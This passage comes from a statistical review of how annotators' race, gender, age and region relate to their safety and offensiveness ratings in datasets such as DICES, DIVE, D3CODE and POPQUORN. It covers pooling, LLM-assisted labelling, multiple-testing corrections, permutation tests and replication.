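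The race-by-gender estimates show how much the gap between women's and men's ratings in each group differs from the gap among White annotators. A positive number means that women's ratings, relative to men's, lean further toward "unsafe" in that group than among White annotators.

| Group | Annotators | Interaction with being a woman | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 24 | −0.77 | −1.46 to −0.08 |
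| Black | 30 | −0.29 | −1.02 to 0.45 |
| South Asian | 46 | 0.45 | −0.14 to 1.04 |
| Indigenous | 10 | 0.13 | −1.08 to 1.33 |
| Latine | 36 | −0.03 | −0.67 to 0.63 |
| Multiracial | 11 | −0.05 | −1.08 to 0.96 |
| Other | 7 | −0.11 | −1.25 to 1.05 |

Only the East Asian interval excludes zero, and it ranges from a negligible effect to a very large one. The 2024 version of the study reports similar estimates of −0.78 (−1.46 to −0.13) for East Asian women and 0.50 (−0.07 to 1.08) for South Asian women.

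Homan and colleagues describe East Asian women as 53.5% less likely than White men to rate conversations as unsafe. That percentage comes from exponentiating the interaction of −0.77, which gives 0.465, and reading the result as an odds ratio. But exponentiated probit coefficients are not odds ratios, and the interaction compares two gender gaps, not East Asian women with White men. Combining all the relevant coefficients gives rough probabilities of an "unsafe" rating for a typical first-phase conversation and an annotator of average severity:

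| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 13% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| South Asian | 13% | 34% |

These differences would matter if they were accurate, but the intervals around them are wide.

This only partly supports the paper's phrase "strong intersectional effects". The evidence that gender gaps vary between groups is reasonable. The East Asian and South Asian interactions differ by about 1.2, or roughly three standard errors, although choosing the two most extreme groups overstates the evidence. The evidence for the size of the effects is weak, as is the evidence for any particular cause. According to the 2024 version, the South Asian category consists almost entirely of annotators in India, so its coefficient mixes ethnicity with nationality. Homan and colleagues also report that South Asian women may have lacked the cultural context for some of the conversations on which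 they disagreed most with others.

Estimates for ten Indigenous annotators differ greatly in precision depending on the kind of interaction. In the model for conversations with expert ratings of harm, the interaction with having no more than a high school education is 1.14, with an interval from −0.23 to 2.75. The interaction with the severity of the conversation is 0.23, with a much narrower interval from 0.03 to 0.43. Each annotator rated both mild and severe conversations, so much of the difference in how severely individuals rate overall cancels out when estimating the severity interaction. Education differs only between people, so the education interaction depends on comparing a handful of individuals in each education group.

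These models are multilevel, but they do little to pool the crossed groups because only the annotators and conversations have random effects. The race-by-gender terms are ordinary coefficients. Their priors (the assumptions a Bayesian model makes before seeing the data) are so wide that the East Asian estimate keeps about 98% of its size. If analysts instead treated the interactions as draws from a distribution with an assumed standard deviation of 0.25, the weight on the East Asian data would be about 0.33. The estimate would shrink from −0.77 to about −0.26, and its interval would include zero.

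### The risk of pooling away a real difference

That example illustrates the main objection to pooling. Researchers often cross categories because they suspect that some group's views differ from what adding the effects of each category would predict, and pooling pulls the group's estimate toward that additive prediction. For Black women, the prediction relies heavily on data from white women and Black men, whose experiences the courts in Crenshaw's cases treated as sufficient for judging Black women's claims. The pull is strongest for the smallest groups because they have the least data of their own.

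Evans and colleagues acknowledge that shrinkage can hide real interactions when samples are small. They also describe a hypothetical analysis of 384 crossed groups in which additive effects explain all but one, so a summary of the whole set would obscure the exception. In the invented study, if 89 cells matched their additive predictions exactly and one lay 0.6 points above its own, the model would typically estimate τ at about 0.06, give the unusual cell's data a weight of 0.16, and place it only 0.1 points above its prediction.

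A thin cell's own average is usually a worse guide than an estimate that borrows from other cells. *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* compared several methods on simulated data with 192 crossed groups. With small samples, each group's own average gave poor estimates, as did a regression with every possible interaction. A model with only additive effects did better than most, but not better than the multilevel model that Evans and colleagues teach. With 50,000 people, or about 260 per group, nearly every method that allowed for interactions beat the additive model. The outcomes were yes-or-no conditions. Fewer methods worked well in small samples for these than for continuous outcomes, so the disadvantage of a cell's own average may be smaller for ratings.

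Pooling also protects against false positives. *Intersectionality and benefit receipt*, which crossed gender, age, education and migration background, used a multilevel model partly because conventional interaction models risk producing too many of them in small groups.

Both sides are right about different cells. For a cell of 13 with τ = 0.10, pooling gives a smaller expected error than the cell's own average as long as the true interaction is below about 0.20 points. If the interactions follow a normal distribution, that holds for about 86 of the 90 cells. Pooling makes the estimates worse for the other four, which are the most distinctive groups in the study. It therefore suits a developer who wants accurate estimates overall, but pooled estimates alone are not a reliable way to find an exceptional group.

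Several steps reduce the conflict. Analysts can publish each cell's own average beside its pooled estimate. In the example with one unusual cell, that average would typically stand out at four standard errors above the prediction. Analysts can also add an interaction to the prediction if they expected it before seeing the data. If the political gap differs by nationality, pooling toward a prediction that includes this difference preserves it. But *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* warns that including every interaction can make the estimates unstable. The most direct remedy is to recruit more people, since the pooled estimate for a cell with 100 annotators keeps most of that cell's difference from the prediction.

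### Correcting model-generated labels with human ones

A language model can rate thousands of replies cheaply, so researchers have tried using its labels to support small groups. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, introduced a method called Perspective-Driven Inference. It builds on an earlier technique that uses human labels to correct a model's average. In its simplest form:

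corrected average = average of all the model's labels + average of (human label − model label)

The second average covers only the items that people have also rated. If the model's average for a group is 2.9 and the group's members rate the same items 0.4 points higher than the model does, the corrected average is 3.3. A biased model therefore doesn't bias the result, as long as there are enough human labels to measure the bias.

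The method is new in how it allocates the human labels. It collects the first batch at random, trains a program to predict the model's error from annotators' demographics, and then samples more labels from groups with high predicted error. This overrepresents some groups, so each label is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested this on the POPQUORN politeness and offensiveness ratings. For each task, they took 1,000 ratings, treated only 200 as available, and repeated this 20 times. The model was GPT-5.2, and the table shows the version with a few labelled examples in its instructions. Errors are in percentage points.

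| Task and method | Labels from people aged 50 and over | Error for people aged 50 and over | Average error over three age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, model only | None collected | 16.3 | 7.5 |
| Politeness, random human labels | 9.2 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| Politeness, Perspective-Driven Inference | 12.2 | 11.2 | 7.1 |
| Offensiveness, model only | None collected | 24.5 | 14.2 |
| Offensiveness, random human labels | 21.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
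| Offensiveness, Perspective-Driven Inference | 25.8 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Human correction helped greatly with offensiveness, but directing the labels helped much less, reducing the error for the oldest group by 0.4 points while raising the error for the youngest from 2.4 to 7.3. Mehrotra and colleagues present directing labels as a way to improve estimates for poorly modelled groups, not as a better method overall. For politeness, the 95% intervals for the oldest group contained the target in 19 of 20 trials with directed labels and 17 of 20 with random labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

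The method also requires the model's errors to differ between groups. In three further datasets, on irony, sarcasm and hate speech, none of 21 tests found a clear difference after correction for multiple testing. The researchers tried the method only on the sarcasm data, where the gap was largest. With it, Black annotators supplied 31.7 labels on average instead of 22.9, but the error for them fell only from 8.7 to 8.2 points.

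None of these tests involved crossed cells. Mehrotra and colleagues handled age, gender and education separately and left combinations to future work, noting that sparse cells would make the errors harder to predict. In the invented study, 200 labels spread over 90 cells would come to about two per cell.

A more basic limit is that model labels cannot correct for a cell's annotators being unusually severe or lenient. The intervals were for the average of the 1,000 ratings already collected, so they do not allow for the chance that other annotators would have been more severe. In the invented study, most of the error comes from which annotators were recruited. Suppose a model predicted perfectly how a cell's average member would rate every reply the chatbot might write, and the cell's 13 annotators all rated the same 50 replies. Using the model would cut the standard error for new replies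 from 0.171 to 0.143 points, but no further, because the correction still depends on how severe those 13 people happen to be.

### Synthetic annotators

Another approach is persona prompting, which asks a language model to answer as a person with given demographic attributes. This could in principle supply ratings for a cell with no annotators.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tested persona prompting on five datasets. The table shows the average distance between the human ratings and the persona ratings from Llama 3.3, which was the best of the four models on most of the datasets. It also shows the average distance for a baseline that always predicts the dataset's average rating. The Safety dataset uses a three-point scale, and the others use a five-point scale.

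| Dataset | Persona prompting | Always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Politeness | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Chatbot safety | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| Toxicity | 0.93 | 1.05 |

The personas did worse than the baseline on two of the five. Their large advantage on safety may partly reflect a weak baseline. If 70% of ratings were 1 and 30% were 3, always predicting the average of 1.6 would give an error of 0.84, while always predicting 1 would give 0.60 without any knowledge of demographics.

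Xu and colleagues then used the synthetic ratings to help train a separate program that predicts individual annotators' ratings. They varied how many synthetic ratings they added and whether they chose the personas at random or to represent clusters of similar annotators. They also compared three ways of combining the data: training on synthetic ratings and then human ones, mixing the two equally, and giving more weight to synthetic ratings that seemed trustworthy or came from rare groups. No combination helped consistently. Mixing improved predictions for offensiveness and safety, but predictions improved little for politeness and not at all for doctors' communication.

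Xu and colleagues took their personas from demographic combinations that already had human annotators, and they measured accuracy by single attributes such as race or age, so their results do not show that personas can stand in for a missing cell. Filling an empty cell would mean relying on the model to be right about a group with no human ratings to check it against. The researchers advise against substituting synthetic ratings for human judgments, partly because synthetic ratings can reduce minority groups to stereotypes.

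Mehrotra and colleagues also found persona prompting unreliable. GPT-5.2's persona ratings of offensiveness for people aged 50 and over were off by 28.4 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had an average error across groups of 48.4 points with personas, compared with 5.3 when given a few labelled examples.

Synthetic ratings are especially misleading when analysts count them as people. Adding 100 personas to a cell of 13 annotators would appear to cut the standard error from 0.143 to about 0.05 points, but the personas share any bias that the model generating them has about that group. It is safer to add each cell's average persona rating to the multilevel model as another predictor. The regression can then use the cells with human ratings to estimate how well the personas predict those ratings, and τ will reflect the remaining errors. If the personas are uninformative,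 their coefficient will be close to zero, and the estimates will depend on the human ratings as before.

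## Testing many cells without being misled by chance

The 34-point gap between White and Black annotators in the "lynching tree" conversation has a 95% interval from about 7 to 61 points. The variance of a share p among n people is p(1 − p)/n, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.36 × 0.64/25 + 0.70 × 0.30/23) = 0.135. Each annotator judged the reply only once, so the calculation needs no correction for repeated ratings.

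That interval would be right for a conversation chosen before anyone had seen the ratings. But Homan and colleagues picked this one as an illustration, and the same 104 people had rated 349 others. All 350 conversations come from DICES, which *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced to show how views of safety vary between populations. If Black and White annotators had identical views on every conversation, chance would still produce a p-value as small as this one's in four or five of them. Among 350 independent comparisons this noisy, the largest gap in one direction would then typically be about 40 points.

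The gap may still be real. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black annotators more sensitive to lynching, which is plausible. If they had written down that prediction for this specific conversation before looking at the ratings, the interval would need no adjustment.

They also mention age and gender gaps in the same conversation. Among annotators, 67% of those from Generation X or older and 55% of those from Generation Z rated the reply unsafe, as did 61% of women and 55% of men. With the group sizes in DICES-350, the intervals for these gaps run from about −10 to 34 percentage points for age and −13 to 25 for gender, so neither gap is distinguishable from zero.

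The conversation is also not typical, since the multilevel model showed no clear variation by race or ethnicity alone across all 1,340 conversations. Part of the gap may also reflect a general tendency to choose "safe", since Prabhakaran and colleagues found that White men in DICES-350 chose it over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. To isolate the reaction to this reply, analysts could subtract the average gap between the two groups on the other 349 conversations.

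### How false findings accumulate

The same problem arises when analysts test many cells. Suppose the invented study compares each of its 90 cells with everyone else at the 5% level, and no cell truly differs. On average, 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 comparisons would give false positives. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99%.

With 13 people in a cell, a gap must be at least 0.28 points to be significant, so these false findings would not look trivial. They would average about 0.34 points. Comparing every pair of cells would produce even more false findings, about 200 from 4,005 comparisons.

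The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 90 tests, the p-value must be below 0.00056. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but it raises the gap needed for significance to 0.50 points.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of declared findings that are false. The table compares the methods when ten of the 90 cells truly differ from everyone else.

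| True gap in the ten cells | Method | True gaps found, on average | False findings, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | No correction | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0.3 points | Bonferroni | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 points | Benjamini-Hochberg | About 1 | Below 0.1 |
| 0.6 points | No correction | 9.9 | 4 |
| 0.6 points | Bonferroni | 7.7 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 points | Benjamini-Hochberg | About 9 | 0.4 |

When the true gaps are 0.3 points, about 40% of the findings are false without correction. The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections each remove nearly all of the false findings, but also most of the true ones, because cells of 13 people provide too little evidence. Benjamini-Hochberg has a clear advantage only when the gaps are large enough for several cells to stand out.

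### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on ten p-values

The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/m, the next with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on, where m is the number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its threshold. Declare that result significant, along with every result above it in the list.

Here it is applied to ten invented p-values, as many as DICES-350 has race-by-gender cells.

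| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below its threshold? | Declared significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.010 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.020 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 to 10 | 0.12, 0.27, 0.41, 0.66, 0.90 | 0.030 to 0.050 | No | No |

Five results have p-values below 0.05, and three remain significant after the correction. The result with p = 0.013 is above its own threshold but remains significant because the next p-value, 0.014, meets a looser threshold. Bonferroni would keep only the result with p = 0.002.

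The outcome depends on which tests are corrected together. If the analyst added ten more tests with p-values above 0.5, the thresholds would halve and only the result with a p-value of 0.002 would remain significant. An analyst who corrects each attribute separately can therefore report more findings than one who corrects all of them together, so a paper should state which tests were corrected together. Prabhakaran and colleagues and Rastogi and colleagues both use the procedure, but neither group specifies this when describing it.

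The 5% limit on false discoveries holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. If the tests may be correlated in any way, the guaranteed limit for ten tests rises to about 15%. Tests on crossed groups tend to be correlated because the same annotators appear in several groups and in the "everyone else" group of many comparisons.

### Shuffling people, not ratings

If an analyst treats each annotator's 50 ratings as independent, most of the p-values will be far too small, and many false findings will pass even after correction. GRASP, Prabhakaran and colleagues' framework for comparing agreement within and between groups, avoids this with a permutation test. The analyst shuffles the demographic profiles among the annotators, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a more extreme result than the real profiles.

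An invented example with six annotators shows why the shuffle must move whole people. Three women have average ratings of 3.9, 3.6 and 3.4, and three men have 3.5, 3.1 and 2.8, so the gap is 0.5 points. Three of the six annotators can be labelled women in 20 ways. Two of these give women a lead of at least 0.5 points, and two more give men a lead that large, so the two-sided p-value is 4/20 = 0.20.

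Now suppose each average comes from 50 ratings, which have a standard deviation of 1 point. Shuffling the 300 ratings individually would spread a severe annotator's ratings over both groups. The shuffled gaps would then have a standard error of only about 0.12 points, and the p-value for the same 0.5-point gap would be below 0.0001.

Shuffling people keeps each person's severity intact and each rating attached to its item, so the test accounts for some items being more harmful than others. It doesn't assume anything about the distribution of the ratings. But it can't make up for having too few people in a group. With three women and three men, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, so no gap can be significant at the 0.05 level.

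The test also doesn't separate correlated attributes. GRASP shuffles each person's race, age and gender together, so the null hypothesis is that ratings are unrelated to the profile as a whole. A significant result for one racial group could be due to its members' ages. Of the 25 White annotators in DICES-350, 18 were in Generation X or older, while 13 of the 23 Black annotators were in Generation Z. Analysts could reduce this problem by shuffling race only within age groups, although this would leave little to shuffle for White millennials, of whom there were only two.

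Age, gender and ethnicity are nearly uncorrelated in DIVE because Rastogi and colleagues recruited about the same number of people for every combination of the three. But they did not balance country of residence. If one ethnic group lived mostly in Britain and the others mostly in the United States, a difference between countries could look like a difference between ethnic groups.

Analysts can also use the shuffles to correct for multiple tests. They record the smallest p-value across all the cells in each shuffle, then count a real result as significant only if its p-value is lower than the smallest p-value in at least 95% of the shuffles. Like Bonferroni, this limits the chance of any false finding to about 5%, but it is usually less strict because it accounts for the correlation between cells.

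### The group association index

GRASP tests how much annotators agree, which is different from how high their ratings are. Its main measure is the group association index (GAI):

GAI = agreement inside the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

Prabhakaran and colleagues measure agreement within the group with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. They measure agreement with outsiders in a similar way, but compare only pairs of people from different groups. A GAI of 1 means members agree with one another no more than they agree with outsiders.

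Two groups can have the same average and still have a high GAI. Suppose everyone in one group calls replies 1 to 5 out of ten unsafe, and everyone in the other calls replies 1 to 4 and 6 unsafe. Each group calls half of the replies unsafe, so the gap between their averages is zero. Agreement within each group is perfect, or 1. People from different groups disagree on two replies in ten, compared with five expected by chance, so agreement between the groups is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6 and the GAI is 1/0.6 = 1.67.

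Two groups can also differ in their average scores without either having a significant GAI. In DIVE, women gave the images an average score of 1.08 for harm to themselves, on a scale from 0 to 4, and men gave 0.85. The GAI was 1.04 for women and 0.98 for men, and neither value was significant after correction. (The GAI calculation used the higher of each person's two scores, for harm to self and harm to others.) Women rated the images as more harmful on average, but they weren't much more alike in which images they objected to. The gap in average scores is therefore better for telling whether one group sees more harm, while the GAI is better for finding groups with a shared pattern of judgments.

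A GAI below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with one another. Asian women in DICES-350 had a GAI of 0.54, because their agreement was 0.073 with one another and 0.134 with outsiders. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that such a group may contain subgroups that agree more with outsiders. But DICES-350 had only nine Asian women, so a few unusual individuals could also produce a GAI this low.

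Because the GAI is a ratio, it can also be large when both kinds of agreement are low. People aged 50 or over in the Sinosphere (D3CODE's name for a region of East Asian countries) have the highest GAI in the dataset, 2.225. Their agreement with one another was 0.137, which was not significantly high. Their GAI is large mainly because their agreement with everyone else was so low, at 0.061.

The choice of agreement measure also matters. Agreement among White annotators in DICES-350 was lower than expected when measured by Krippendorff's alpha, but significantly high when measured by the average share of annotators choosing the most popular answer. Both can be true because people who nearly always answer "safe" will often give the same answer, and alpha discounts agreement that arises this way. Prabhakaran and colleagues report seven measures for each of 74 groups in the two datasets, or 518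 results, so anyone looking for a striking result has many chances to find one.

### How many groups survive

The table counts the GAIs that were significant at p < 0.05 and those that remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

| Dataset | Groups tested | Number of groups | p < 0.05 | Survive correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Single attributes | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| DICES-350 | Race by gender | 10 | 5 | 1 |
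| D3CODE | Single attributes | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| D3CODE | Region by age or gender | 40 | 14 | 5 |
| DIVE | Single attributes | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| DIVE | Pairs of age, gender and ethnicity | 31 | 8 | 2 |

Of the 81 groups defined by two attributes, 27 passed the uncorrected test and eight still passed after correction. GRASP calculates its p-value from only the shuffles on the same side as the observed value, without doubling the result, and groups can be significant in either direction. A group with no association therefore has about a 10% chance of reaching p < 0.05, rather than the usual 5%. If all three datasets used this definition, about eight of the 27 would be expected by chance.

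Prabhakaran and colleagues note that they found many more significant results than chance would predict. This excess suggests that some associations are real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the tests are correlated. A few unusual annotators can affect the results for several groups at once, so false positives tend to cluster. Repeating the count on each shuffled dataset would show how often five of ten cells are significant when demographics are irrelevant.

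These are the eight survivors:

| Group | Dataset | People | Agreement inside | Agreement with others | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | DICES-350 | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| North American women | D3CODE | 325 | 0.153 | 0.116 | 1.31 |
| Sinosphere, aged 30 to 50 | D3CODE | 228 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 0.41 |
| Sinosphere, aged 50 or over | D3CODE | 104 | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, aged 18 to 30 | D3CODE | 320 | 0.146 | 0.107 | 1.37 |
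| Western Europe, aged 18 to 30 | D3CODE | 259 | 0.177 | 0.126 | 1.40 |
| Black millennials | DIVE | About 42 | 0.307 | 0.237 | 1.29 |
| Black Generation Z | DIVE | About 42 | 0.326 | 0.235 | 1.38 |

Even the most cohesive of these groups has an internal agreement of only 0.33, so Black Generation Z annotators do not share a single view. They disagree with one another a great deal, though somewhat less than they disagree with other people.

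Survival also doesn't show that crossing the attributes mattered. North American women have a GAI of 1.31, the same as North Americans as a whole. Young people in Sub-Saharan Africa have 1.37, compared with 1.36 for the entire region. Region alone explains both results. Crossing seems more informative for the two Sinosphere groups, whose region has a GAI of 1.00, and for White men, since White annotators have 0.91 and men 1.07. Analysts could test whether age adds anything for Black annotators in DIVE, whose overall GAI is 1.12, by shuffling the age groups among those annotators only.

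The result for White men comes from nine people, who form only 36 pairs. Multiracial women in DICES-350 have a more extreme GAI, 0.31, but there are only four of them, and the value is not significant even before correction. The most extreme estimates often come from the smallest groups, so ranking cells by GAI is risky.

Prabhakaran and colleagues write that the GAI of 2.17 for people with non-binary genders in D3CODE is significant after correction, but both of their tables mark it as significant only before correction. The counts above follow the tables. The group, listed as "Other", has 41 members, few of whom rated the same texts. Annotators worked on about 130 batches of 35 texts each. If the 41 people were spread over the batches at random, only about six pairs would have shared one, and the group's internal agreement would depend on those pairs.

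None of the three analyses reports a GAI for a group defined by three attributes. Prabhakaran and colleagues limited how far they explored intersections to reduce the risk of fishing for significant results. Rastogi and colleagues state in their introduction that groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity together are more cohesive than groups defined by one attribute, but their GAI tables cover groups defined by at most two. They also rank the 30 fully crossed cells by how well their ratings correlate with those of the other cells. South Asian women of Generation Z come first and Black men of Generation X come last, but some cell would come last even if all 30 had the same true correlation.

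The results for two attributes only weakly support the claim about cohesion. GAIs range from 0.97 to 1.12 for single attributes and from 0.83 to 1.38 for combinations of age and ethnicity, but the averages are almost the same, at 1.03 and 1.05. Smaller groups have noisier GAIs, so some of the extra spread would appear even if crossing had no effect on cohesion.

Uncorrected results can still help researchers decide what to look at next. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on these data, used GAIs to choose whose written comments to examine. It selected Black, East Asian and White women, whose GAIs in the later paper are significant only before correction. White women mentioned a broader range of problems, particularly stereotypes about nationalities and professions, while the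 comments of the other two groups showed no notable differences in reasoning. Reading some comments takes little effort, so a chance result does little harm at that stage. However, only 8.4% of the ratings had comments, and people who choose to write them may not be typical of their group.

### A significant age difference of almost nothing

Rastogi and colleagues found a significant age difference in DIVE (p < 0.01), but the probability that a Generation Z annotator gives a higher score than a Generation X annotator was only 0.503. This probability is a normalised Mann-Whitney statistic, which compares every rating in one group with every rating in the other and counts a tie as half. The average scores for harm to self were 0.96 for Generation X and millennials and 0.97 for Generation Z.

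The significance of the difference is also doubtful. According to the appendix to the DIVE paper, the researchers controlled for other attributes when comparing men and women by calculating the statistic separately for each combination of age, ethnicity and image topic, then summing the results, weighted by their share of the data. This prevents a difference in topics or ethnic mix from appearing as a gender gap. But the appendix describes no adjustment for each person having rated about 50 images.

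The table gives a rough estimate of how much that could matter, assuming two groups with equal numbers of ratings. With n ratings in each group and no ties, the standard error of the probability is about 1/√(6n) if all ratings are independent. The last column multiplies the standard errors by 3.6, the increase in the reanalysis of the POPQUORN offensiveness ratings, where people also rated about 50 items each.

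| Comparison | Harm to | Probability of a higher score | Standard errors from 0.5, ratings independent | Standard errors from 0.5, repeated ratings allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Self | 0.55 | 15.5 | 4.3 |
| Women and men | Others | 0.52 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Black and White | Self | 0.57 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Black and White | Others | 0.53 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Generation Z and Generation X | Self | 0.503 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
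| Generation Z and Generation X | Others | 0.502 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gender and ethnic differences in harm to self remain clear after the correction. The differences in harm to others are uncertain because their test statistics fall just below the usual threshold of 1.96, although the paper gives p < 0.01 for both. The correction is approximate because annotators may vary more or less when judging images than Reddit comments, and ties would make the standard errors slightly smaller.

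For age, a probability of 0.503 would not be significant even if all the ratings were independent. The p-value comes from a different test, a modified Kruskal-Wallis test that compares all three age groups at once. It may be small because this test adds up differences within many subgroups, whatever their direction. Each combination of age, gender and ethnicity has only about 21 people, so differences in individual severity could produce a small p-value even if age had no effect. With the allowance for repeated ratings, the 95% interval for the probability is about 0.475 to 0.531, so the data are compatible with a small age difference in either direction.

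*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models used in second-language education, uses the first of Steen and Markert's remedies by applying the Mann-Whitney test to the annotators' averages. It reports the rank-biserial correlation as the effect size. This equals twice the probability of a higher score, minus 1, so it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no tendency either way. A probability of 0.55 becomes 0.10, and 0.503 becomes 0.006. For DIVE, averaging by annotator would replace nearly 32,000 ratings with 637 averages.

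## How often reported group differences hold up

Correcting for multiple tests limits how many false findings a study reports, but it cannot show whether the findings that remain would appear again with other annotators. Researchers can check this in three ways.

A new-annotator check repeats the analysis on other people who rated the same texts. A gap that came only from the individuals who happened to join the original pool should disappear. A cross-dataset check repeats the analysis on a dataset with different texts, instructions and recruitment to test how widely a gap applies. A prediction check fits a model to some annotators' ratings and uses it to predict other annotators' ratings from their attributes.

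A real difference between groups can show up in one test but not in another. Suppose older annotators object more than younger ones to comments containing slurs. The difference should recur when new people rate the same comments, but it may disappear in a dataset with few slurs. It may also be too small compared with the differences between individuals to improve predictions of any one person's ratings.

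### Contradictory results from a true gap

Suppose two teams independently study the same true gap, each with 30% power, which is the invented study's power to detect a gap of 0.29 points between two cells of 13. Both teams will find a significant gap 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Only one will find it 42% of the time, and their papers will then seem to contradict each other.

| Power of each study | Both significant | Only one significant | Neither significant | Share of significant results that are true (90 cells, ten true differences) |
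|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 32% | 64% | 33% |
| 30% | 9% | 42% | 49% | 43% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 56% |
| 80% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 67% |

The last column is for a single study and uses the earlier example, in which ten of the invented study's 90 cells truly differ from everyone else and analysts make no correction. At 20% power, they find on average two of the ten real differences and four false ones that arise by chance, so only a third of the significant results are true. A cell of 13 annotators has 20% power when it differs from everyone else by 0.16 points.

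If another team repeated that study at the same size, it would confirm on average only 0.5 of the six gaps, made up of 0.4 true gaps (2 × 0.2) and 0.1 false gaps that happen to point the same way again (4 × 0.025). The team might conclude that none of the gaps exist, although two of them do. A follow-up of only the six cells, with about 80 people in each and a large comparison group, would have 80% power. On average, it would confirm 1.6 of the two true gaps and still 0.1 of the four false ones.

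Combining estimates can also resolve an apparent contradiction. Suppose two studies with 13 people per cell estimate the same gap at 0.45 points (p ≈ 0.03) and 0.15 points (p ≈ 0.46). Only the first estimate is significant, but the difference between them is only one standard error, and their average of 0.30 is significant (p ≈ 0.04). Counting significant papers ignores how close the estimates are. Ten studies with 30% power would on average produce three significant results and seven null ones, and a reviewer might call the evidence mixed. Pooling all ten would detect the gap more than 99% of the time.

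### The same model on four datasets

Published studies also use different statistical methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Maurer and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the same kind of regression to four English datasets of harmful language. One of them, CTDP, contains comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan that Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. The table gives the size of each dataset after cleaning.

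| Dataset | Rating scale | Texts | Annotators | Ratings | Part analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | Offensiveness, 5 points | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | All |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Hate speech, 3 points | 3,556 | 1,385 | 17,693 | All |
| D3CODE | Toxicity, 5 points | 4,402 | 4,309 | 139,379 | Two random halves of the annotators |
| CTDP | Offensiveness, 5 points | 97,489 | 10,958 | 221,087 | Three random subsets, about 16% of the data |

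Each regression predicts a rating from the annotator's attributes, properties of the text such as the number of hateful words, and interactions between two attributes or between an attribute and a text property. Each regression also has random intercepts for annotators and texts.

The POPQUORN model has 455 effects. Even if all of them were zero, an ordinary regression would give about 45 of them a 90% interval that excluded zero. To limit such false findings, Maurer and colleagues used a horseshoe prior, which assumes that most effects are close to zero and a few are large. It pulls small, uncertain estimates almost to zero and leaves large, precise ones nearly unchanged, whereas the partial pooling described earlier moves all equally precise estimates by the same fraction. The researchers counted an effect as surviving if its 90% interval still excluded zero.

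No annotator attribute survived as a main effect in POPQUORN or Measuring Hate Speech. Seven effects survived in POPQUORN, and five came from properties of the text, such as hateful words, words with negative sentiment, and mentions of national, religious or political groups. The other two were interactions between the text and an annotator attribute. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings, and the gender gap varied with how many people a comment named.

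In Measuring Hate Speech, 11 of the 15 effects that held up were properties of the text, and one was an interaction between political ideology and age. Older conservative annotators gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. These age gaps widened toward both ends of the political range. They would largely cancel in an average over all ideologies, so a study that tested age alone could miss them.

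The other three surviving differences each paired an annotator attribute with a property of the text, and one was probably an artefact. Hindu annotators seemed to respond differently to comments with many slang words, misspellings and non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues traced this to how the comments were assigned. By coincidence, more Hindu annotators had received such comments, and they tended to rate them as not hateful. A strict prior cannot prevent this kind of error, because the pattern is present in the data.

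The comparison between the two datasets gives little support to demographic effects. The only effect that held up in both was that of words with negative sentiment, which doesn't involve the annotators' attributes. However, the datasets differ in task, scale, texts and recruitment, so a group difference could be real in only one of them.

The missing main effects are also weaker evidence against group differences than they seem. In the refit of the original POPQUORN regression with annotator intercepts, the gap between Black and Asian annotators had a standard error of 0.16 points. At that standard error, an ordinary test would detect a true gap of 0.2 points only about a quarter of the time. The horseshoe prior also pulls uncertain estimates like this one closer to zero.

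### New annotators from the same pool

Each text in D3CODE has about 32 ratings, which is enough to check whether effects found with one set of annotators also appear with another. Maurer and colleagues randomly split its annotators into two halves, which had rated the same texts under the same instructions, and fitted one model to each half. About half of the surviving effects appeared in both models.

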